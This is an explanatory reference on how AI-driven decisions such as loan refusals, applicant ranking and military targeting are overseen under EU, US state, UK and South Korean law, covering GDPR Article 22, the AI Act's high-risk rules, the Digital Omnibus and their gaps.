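# Where oversight of AI-driven decisions is weakest, and proposals to close the gaps

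## What is oversight of an AI-driven decision, and how can its strength be compared?

An AI-driven decision is one that an AI system makes, or that a person makes based on the system's output. Social media companies use AI to choose which posts a user sees, armed forces to pick out possible targets, employers to sort job applicants, health insurers to judge requests for treatment, and police forces to decide whom to stop. Oversight of such a decision means the rules, checks, outside inspection, review and remedies that apply to it before and after it is made.

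The amount of oversight depends heavily on the field. Some AI-driven decisions aren't covered by any binding rule. Others are covered by a rule that no authority enforces, which may leave the people affected no better off than if there were no rule.

### From data to appeal

Most AI-driven decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, have five steps: data, model output, human approval, action and appeal. A check can happen at any step, and which step it is determines the mistakes it can catch.

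The lender begins by collecting data on the applicant's income, debts and repayment record. A check at this step limits which data the lender may use. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive, bars lenders from using social networks as a source. It also excludes the kinds of data that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as health records. A model then turns the data into a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A check at this step involves testing the model. For example, the lender can run it on old applications whose outcomes it already knows and compare the error rates for different groups of people.

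In many organisations, an employee next reviews the output and approves or overrides it. This check is useful only if the employee has the time and authority to disagree, and experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it) give some reason to doubt the check's value. The organisation then sends the refusal, and a duty to notify the applicant belongs to this stage.

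Appeal, the last step, works only if somebody notices the mistake and has the patience to contest it. A single applicant cannot see whether the model treats one group worse than another. An appeal can get an applicant a loan that a bank first refused, but it is of little use after an action that nobody can reverse, such as a military strike. Nearly all the useful checks on military decisions therefore have to come before the action.

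### Systems that decide and systems that advise

A solely automated decision is one with no meaningful human involvement. In decision support, the AI scores or recommends, and a person formally decides. The law may treat the two differently even when the outcome and the reason for it are the same. For example, two banks might use the same scoring model to refuse an applicant. If software sends the refusal and no employee sees it, the decision is solely automated. If a clerk reads the score and presses the button, the bank has used decision support.

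Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing where those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025), lists the exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a statute authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. On a literal reading, Article 22 does not apply to the second bank, because the clerk is involved. On that reading, a company could easily avoid the rule by adding a person to the process, so disputes are mostly about how much that person really did.

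The European Court of Justice narrowed that workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Clyde & Co, the court held that calculating a credit score can fall under Article 22 when the score significantly influences whether a lender grants the loan. Other EU laws have looser triggers. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, provides a right to an explanation that can apply even where Article 22 does not. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive applies wherever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, while Article 22 requires a decision based "solely" on it, so applicants keep their rights under the Directive even when a clerk takes part.

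The debate on weapons involves a similar distinction. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action. Software that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside that definition, no matter how closely the officer follows its recommendations.

### Six questions for comparing sectors

A bank, a social network and an army have little in common, so comparing their oversight requires questions that apply to all three. This reference uses six of its own, listed below. No statute or standards body prescribes them, and other authors might well choose different ones.

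1. Does a binding rule cover the decision? Voluntary principles do not count, and neither do bills that no legislature has passed.
2. Must someone check the system before its use? The check may be a test, an audit or an impact assessment, and it matters whether the operator does it alone.
3. Does the affected person find out? This includes learning that AI played a part, as well as learning the result.
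4. Can a person with authority change the result? Someone who may only pass on a complaint does not meet this test.
5. Can outsiders inspect the system? Outsiders here are regulators, researchers, journalists or courts, and each may have different access.
6. Does a body with powers enforce the rule and offer a remedy? A fine and compensation are separate things, and a sector can have one without the other.

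The answers should not be added up into a score, because some safeguards depend on others. Where no binding rule exists, the operator can withdraw any notice or review it offers. A right of appeal is nearly worthless to people who never learn of the decision.

### A refused bank loan in the EU

For example, a consumer in the EU applies online for a personal loan in December 2026. The bank's software scores the application and refuses it within seconds.

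Binding rules cover this decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies because no employee took part, and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive would apply even if one had. Member states must write the directive into their own law and, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023), apply that law from 20 November 2026. Some are late. In October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Brussels had given Spain two months to adapt its consumer credit rules. Two days after the November deadline, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reported that implementation still varied between countries. An applicant in a country that is late may have to rely on the GDPR for now.

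Checks before use are weaker. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for automated decisions of this kind, but the bank carries it out itself. Article 18 requires lenders to set up and document procedures for assessing creditworthiness. It does not require anyone to test the model. The AI Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

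Under Article 18, the bank must inform the applicant of the refusal without delay. It must also tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If she asks, the bank must give her a "clear and comprehensible explanation" that covers the logic and risks of the processing. The GDPR also requires meaningful information about the logic involved. Clyde & Co interpret a second European Court of Justice ruling, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to mean that a generic description is not enough and that she must be able to understand the reasons for her own refusal.

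Article 18 also lets her give the bank her own view and ask for a person to review both the assessment and the decision. But the same article allows a bank to lend only where the assessment indicates that the borrower will probably repay, so the reviewer cannot approve the loan out of sympathy. He has to find an error or omission in the first assessment, and the directive does not specify how thoroughly he must look for one.

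The weakest points are outside inspection and the lack of a test before use. The explanation covers the applicant's own case, and a data protection authority can investigate the bank, but Article 18 does not give researchers, journalists or consumer groups access to the scoring model. If the model systematically underrates recent immigrants, for example, an explanation of one applicant's case is unlikely to reveal the pattern.

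Regulators enforce the rules on automated decisions, but only occasionally. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the commissioner's interim report on the year's fines, the company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records a similar case from 2023, in which the Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 after one customer complained.

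Both cases began when people asked for reasons and did not get them, so we can learn little from the fines about lenders that give tidy explanations but use poor models. A fine also doesn't compensate the applicant, who would have to go to court for that. Courts have sometimes awarded compensation. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home or buying insurance.

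### Counting documents instead

Asking six questions about every sector is slow. Counting the laws and policies that deal with AI in each sector would be quicker, and two American research groups have done this on a large scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* classifies the documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains.

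The researchers used a language model to read the documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) presents the pilot, which compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and CSET reports that they then ran it on more than 950 documents. The current version, from an MIT AI Risk Initiative snapshot of 23 March 2026, covers over 1,000. For each document, the model scored each of 14 economic sectors 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention or 3 for "good coverage", which means an explicit description of governance measures, controls or obligations, typically several sentences long.

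The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that public administration, scientific research, information and national security came up most often in the set of documents, while accommodation and food, administrative support, and real estate came up least. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for the 684 US federal documents in the set. Some of those counts appear below.

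| Sector | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Of those, documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 (68%) |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 (69%) |
| Scientific services | 392 | 161 (41%) |
| Information | 310 | 139 (45%) |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 (39%) |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 (39%) |
| Real estate and rental | 48 | 8 (17%) |
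| Management and administrative support | 36 | 0 |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 | 2 (6%) |

Sectors near the bottom of this table may still be protected, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI. Hung and colleagues compared the counts with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of 24 types of AI risk. No other sector had a larger gap between rated vulnerability and number of mentions, but banks are subject to many of the laws that AGORA leaves out. In the loan example, too, the provision now in force that does the most for the refused applicant is Article 18, which refers to "automated processing" and never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

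The make-up of the archive is also a problem. Most of its documents are American, most of those are federal, and many never became law. Among the documents that the model classified as "hard law", meaning texts with legally binding obligations, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts only 43% as enacted and 46% as defunct. Yet a defunct bill adds as much to a sector's total as a statute in force, and a minor clause adds as much as a major executive order. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the models tend to over-attribute coverage when a text contains governance-related language, and the method was tried on only six documents before it was used to sort a thousand. Such errors probably don't change the broad ranking, since 415 mentions is far more than 33, but they could account for small differences between sectors.

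One attempt to score enforcement as well produced bleaker results. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) rated how 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies handle eight groups of AI risk. Only 2% of the document-risk pairs had specific provisions backed by audits, penalties or an oversight body, and nearly all of these came from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. One person scored a hand-picked list that leans towards the most advanced AI models, and the results are sorted by risk instead of by sector. They still suggest that simply counting mentions of a risk can hide a lack of enforcement.

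National security leads the table on mentions and comes within a point of the top on detail, but those scores don't show that the military use of AI is tightly restricted. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a two-part analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs the archive, examined the 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the laws that authorise US defence spending. One provision requires the Pentagon's chief AI officer to design a pilot programme for aerial refuelling logistics. Another requires the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy promoting AI tools that need no programming, including incentives for using them.

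Texts like these may score highly for coverage because they are explicit and detailed, even if they don't restrict any system. Most of the 147 provisions commission studies, provide support or bring officials and companies together, and the Emerging Technology Observatory found very few that place concrete requirements on AI systems. The provisions rarely include penalties or other incentives for compliance. The archive may miss some restraints because some rules on military AI are classified. In the public statutes, though, Congress has mostly asked the armed forces to study and adopt AI, and has seldom limited the decisions they make with it.

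## Which decisions does European Union law cover, and which does it leave out?

EU law regulates AI-driven decisions in two ways, both with large gaps. The AI Act regulates AI systems, mainly by placing duties on the companies that build them. Article 22 of the GDPR regulates the decisions themselves, whatever software is used, and gives rights to the person affected.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

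The Act covers only software that meets its definition of an AI system, which requires the software to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed formula in a spreadsheet would normally not meet this definition, even if a benefits office used it to refuse thousands of claims.

For software that passes, the provider (the company or public body that puts the system on the market or into service) first checks the bans in Article 5. These cover social scoring, predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet. Several bans have exceptions. Employers and schools, for example, may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system is legal but high-risk. Police may not run live facial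 recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding certain victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes.

If no ban applies, the provider turns to Annex III, which lists specific high-risk uses in eight fields.

| Field | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
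| Education and training | Deciding admissions, evaluating learning, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Ranking applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Judging eligibility for benefits, scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, prioritising emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk of reoffending, evaluating the reliability of evidence |
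| Migration, asylum and borders | Assessing the risk that a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system in one of the eight fields is high-risk only if its use is listed. The list includes software that ranks job applicants, but not software that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording.

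Adding a person to the process does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission explains that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same whether or not an employee approves each result. The AI Act is therefore much harder to avoid this way than Article 22 of the GDPR.

An AI system also counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. Many medical devices meet these conditions. For systems that are not high-risk, companies have light duties or none. A company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and must label deepfakes. It has no such duty for a spam filter, though the filter's provider may sign up to a voluntary code.

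### Duties for providers and deployers

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If an employer buys software that ranks applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The provider has most of the duties. Articles 9 to 15 require it to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps records. It must also make the system suitably accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before sale, the provider formally checks the system against these requirements, which is called a conformity assessment, and registers it in an EU database. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most Annex III systems, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. After sale, the provider must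 monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, points out that this duty covers few private companies. It applies to public bodies, private operators that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that ranks applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment.

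### Ways out of the high-risk rules

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a contractor supplies an army with software that ranks buildings as possible targets, none of the Act's duties apply to that software, although few AI-driven decisions could do more harm. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use for these purposes, if the contractor sells the same software to a police force for picking out suspects, the Act covers that use.

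Article 6(3) exempts some systems that are on the list. The provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past human decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for a later assessment.

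The European Commission gives the example of software that scans visa files, sorts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. This software could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also labelled some documents "useful" and others "less useful", because the labels might sway the officer who decides the case. Systems never qualify if they profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, finances, reliability or performance at work.

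The provider judges for itself whether its system meets a condition for exemption. It has to document its reasoning and register the system, but it can start selling without waiting for approval. Meeting one condition is enough, so no one separately tests whether the system is harmless. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, shortened the public registration form. One of the deleted entries was the provider's summary of why it considers the system exempt.

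A provider needs no exemption if Annex III doesn't list the decision. The list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car insurance. A motor insurer could therefore use AI to set each driver's premium from data on driving habits, and the model would not be high-risk, even if some people who need a car to get to work could no longer afford one. Wachter lists other omissions, including most of finance, consumer chatbots, pricing algorithms and the recommender systems that select what people see online. The European Parliament had tried to add recommender systems to the list.

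Everyday use of general-purpose assistants is harder to classify. A manager at a small firm might paste forty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. Ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use, but the chatbot's classification depends on the purpose its provider describes in its instructions, terms and advertising. If the provider presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters comparing candidates. A provider that clearly excludes hiring in all its materials can stay outside the high-risk rules.

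The provider's duties might then pass to the manager's firm. Article 25 gives them to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. It isn't clear whether pasting CVs into a chat window counts as changing the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If it does count, a firm of ten people would have to produce technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for a chatbot it did not build and cannot inspect. Few such firms are likely to know this, and an authority would probably hear of the practice only if somebody complained.

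These readings could still change. The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Do the exceptions hollow out the Act?

Wachter, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that lobbying by technology companies and member states weakened much of the Act. She mainly criticizes Article 6(3). Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a system built for a listed use was automatically high-risk. The final text lets the provider argue that such a system is not high-risk, a change the European Parliament's legal office objected to. Wachter considers the four conditions for doing so vague and far-reaching. Authorities can ask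 to see a provider's assessment, but the public cannot, and Wachter doubts that the authorities will have the time or resources to check many of them.

She also finds the duties too vague. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias in their data, but it does not define bias or set an acceptable level. A provider that picks a common statistical test may still break the law. In earlier work, Wachter and her colleagues found that thirteen of twenty popular fairness measures did not meet the standards of European and UK non-discrimination law. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, but private standards bodies write them, and Wachter questions these bodies' democratic legitimacy.

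The European Commission says the closed list keeps the rules proportionate. Most AI systems in the eight fields do not decide anything important, and requiring a full risk management system for software that schedules job interviews would make little sense. The Commission adds that providers must read the Article 6(3) conditions narrowly, that they cannot escape the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, and that authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The Commission must also review the list every year and can add new uses, but it can also remove them.

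The Commission has the stronger argument on Article 6(3), at least for decisions about individuals. Software that scores an applicant, a borrower or a benefit claimant nearly always profiles that person, which rules out the exemption. A provider could still wrongly conclude that it isn't profiling anyone, and an authority would discover the mistake only by checking. Wachter's objection to the list itself is harder to answer. Proportionality is a good reason to exempt a calendar tool, but it doesn't explain why AI that prices health insurance needs testing and AI that prices car insurance doesn't. Neither side has results to cite yet, because the high-risk duties have never applied.

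### What applies after the Digital Omnibus

Those duties were due to start in August 2026. A few days before the deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and that many member states had not set up their authorities in time. The new timetable is as follows.

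| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and a duty to train staff in using AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
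| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus requires organisations only to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas they previously had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves out AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moves to its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Providers and deployers of all AI systems can now, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, which may help people at risk of discrimination. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this.

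The postponement also enlarges an older gap, because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers every copy of a model, not just those already sold. A company could therefore launch a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027 and sell it to new employers for years without meeting those duties. Software rarely stays the same for that long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but there is no final deadline for systems used by private employers, banks and insurers.

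In December 2026, an employer that ranks applicants with AI must respect the AI Act's bans, so it may not analyse their emotions on video. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the bans or the duties for general-purpose models. But the Act does not yet require anyone to test the ranking software for bias, keep records of its output or have a person oversee it. Until December 2027, applicants depend on other laws, mainly non-discrimination law and the GDPR.

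### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 covers the automatic rejection of a job application and the refused loan described earlier, since both would normally be serious enough to qualify. When a contract or the person's consent allows a solely automated decision, the organisation must still let the person demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data. If a clerk confirms every score within seconds, the review is only token and Article 22 still applies. This is hard to prove because the applicant rarely knows what the clerk did.

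On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice decided a case about a different arrangement, in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A lender had turned down a German consumer after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to lend.

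The court disagreed. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to answer to the consumer. The lender could say that an employee had made the decision, and it could not explain a score it had not calculated. SCHUFA could explain the score but would say it had made no decision. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so companies must comply even if nobody objects.

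The ruling does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. The judges did not need to settle this, because the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. A lender that carefully reviewed its low scores and overruled a third of them would have a stronger claim to have made its own decision. The reasoning is not specific to credit, so it could plausibly extend to a company that sells employers scores for job applicants.

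Even on this broad reading, Article 22 cannot replace the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It does not require anyone to test a model for accuracy, and it does not help people whose case was properly considered by a human reviewer who saw a biased score. Yazgan (2026) similarly argues in *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the GDPR was never designed as a complete set of rules for AI.

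The Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus package, which the Commission published on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The new wording would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help online lenders in particular.

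The regulation of July 2026 amends the AI Act and two product safety laws but leaves Article 22 unchanged. This amendment to Article 22 is in a separate bill on data rules, whose progress is less clear, so anyone who relies on the article should check its current wording.

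## How do other countries cover the same decisions?

Few countries outside the EU regulate AI-driven decisions through one general law. South Korea's approach is close to the EU's. The United States leaves most regulation to its states, the United Kingdom relies on data protection law and existing regulators, and China writes separate rules for each technology. These laws differ in which decisions they cover, what triggers their duties, whom they exempt and who enforces them. Some, like Article 22 of the GDPR, do not apply when a person takes a real part in the decision.

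### Colorado, California and Texas

The United States has no general federal law on AI, but some older federal laws apply whatever software a company uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them. Federal agencies also have rules for their own use of AI. But the broad rules on companies' automated decisions come from the states.

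Colorado passed such a law in 2024, requiring companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit was pending, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May the governor signed a replacement. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments, which businesses had criticised, towards disclosure and consumer rights.

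The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Its duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For example, the law covers a Denver landlord who uses a tenant-screening score to choose between applicants, even though he makes the decision himself.

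The landlord must tell applicants in advance that he uses the software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If he turns someone down, he has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct false data and ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". These requirements are demanding, but the landlord has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The applicant also has no right to correct the score itself.

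The new law does not require anyone to test the software for bias, although state anti-discrimination law still applies to the result. The exemptions are also wide. Product recommendations, search and content moderation do not count as consequential decisions. Insurers subject to an older Colorado law on insurance algorithms automatically count as complying. Most of the new law does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers and most hospitals, except when they make employment decisions. So although health care is on the list of covered fields, many of the organisations that provide or pay for it have few duties. The list does not include police stops.

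Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. He has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. The Chamber asks for at least twelve months after the rules are final before the first duties take effect. EPIC, a privacy group, and other consumer advocates have asked for stronger rules.

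California's rules on automated decision-making technology start on the same day as Colorado's law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows that they differ in scope. Colorado's law has no size threshold, while California's rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making for the rules to apply. If the Denver landlord moved his business to Los Angeles, he could avoid the rules by understanding the score, weighing it against the rest of the application and keeping the authority to decide.

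People whom California's rules do cover get more protection than they would in Colorado. The business must explain beforehand how the software works and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. The state's privacy agency and its attorney general enforce the rules.

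Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a few uses of AI, including building or using a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. If an employer's software rejects women twice as often as men, that alone does not prove a violation. The law doesn't require the employer to notify applicants, explain a refusal or offer human review. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix violations.

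### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a national standard to replace the state laws. A federal statute can override, or "preempt", state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to a new litigation task force, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but other parts of the plan had stalled by May. The administration has also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*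 (2026).

An executive order cannot overturn a state law; only Congress and the courts can, according to JD Supra's *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*. But the order does outline the statute the administration wants. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* lists the state laws this statute would leave alone, such as those on child safety, data centres and the state's own purchases. Hiring, lending and housing aren't on that list, so a statute along these lines could override much of what Colorado and California have written.

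In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the draft concerned state laws on AI development. Most of Colorado's duties would probably remain in force under such a statute because they fall on organisations that use the software, but the statute might override the documentation that Colorado requires from developers.

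Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a strong federal law in early 2027, with narrower preemption than Obernolte and Trahan want. Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

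The president could still veto the bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for light regulation, because the administration opposes anything heavier. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

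Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should act instead of the states because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That argument supports federal control of the most advanced models better than it supports federal control of tenant screening. Hashim's forecast is also about testing and approving powerful models. Even a strong federal law might therefore do nothing to help a rejected tenant, and its clause preempting state law could affect her more than any other part.

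### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, which allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects only on the basis of contract, statute or explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles allow these decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including the company's own "legitimate interests".

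A British letting agency can now use software to reject prospective tenants without asking for their consent or showing that a contract makes automation necessary. The old limits still apply to especially sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. If the software used an applicant's medical history, the agency would need either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis.

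The company must still tell people about the decision, let them give their view, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The old rule required the company to justify automating the decision at all. Now the rejected tenant has to object afterwards, so the safeguards help only people who use them.

The rule still covers only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", so it excludes decision support that a person genuinely reviews. The Act does not say exactly how much involvement is meaningful. Ministers can settle this for particular kinds of decision through regulations that Parliament approves, so a future government could widen or narrow the safeguards without a new Act. The data protection regulator enforces the rules and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

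The UK has no general AI law because successive governments preferred to rely on existing regulators. A 2023 white paper gave those regulators five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. The Conservative government of the time argued that a broad law could hold back innovation and would soon be out of date. In 2024, the Labour government that followed promised binding rules, but only for developers of the most powerful models. Relying on existing regulators works best in fields with a strong regulator, such as banking and medicines. The white paper adds little for job applicants because recruitment has no strong regulator.

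### South Korea's high-impact category

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, its main duties apply to systems used in listed fields. A system counts as "high-impact" if it operates in one of these fields and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment and public services. Another field covers evaluations that seriously affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions.

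A company that offers a high-impact system must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and, as far as technically possible, be able to explain the system's results and main criteria. The company decides whether its system is high-impact, though it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The law encourages but does not require companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

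These duties apply to companies that develop AI or provide products and services based on it. An employer that buys software to rank applicants may count only as a "user". In that case the vendor must inform the employer, but the Act doesn't require the employer to inform the applicants. The country's data protection law partly fills this gap. Since March 2024 it has given people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions and, with exceptions, a right to refuse those that significantly affect them.

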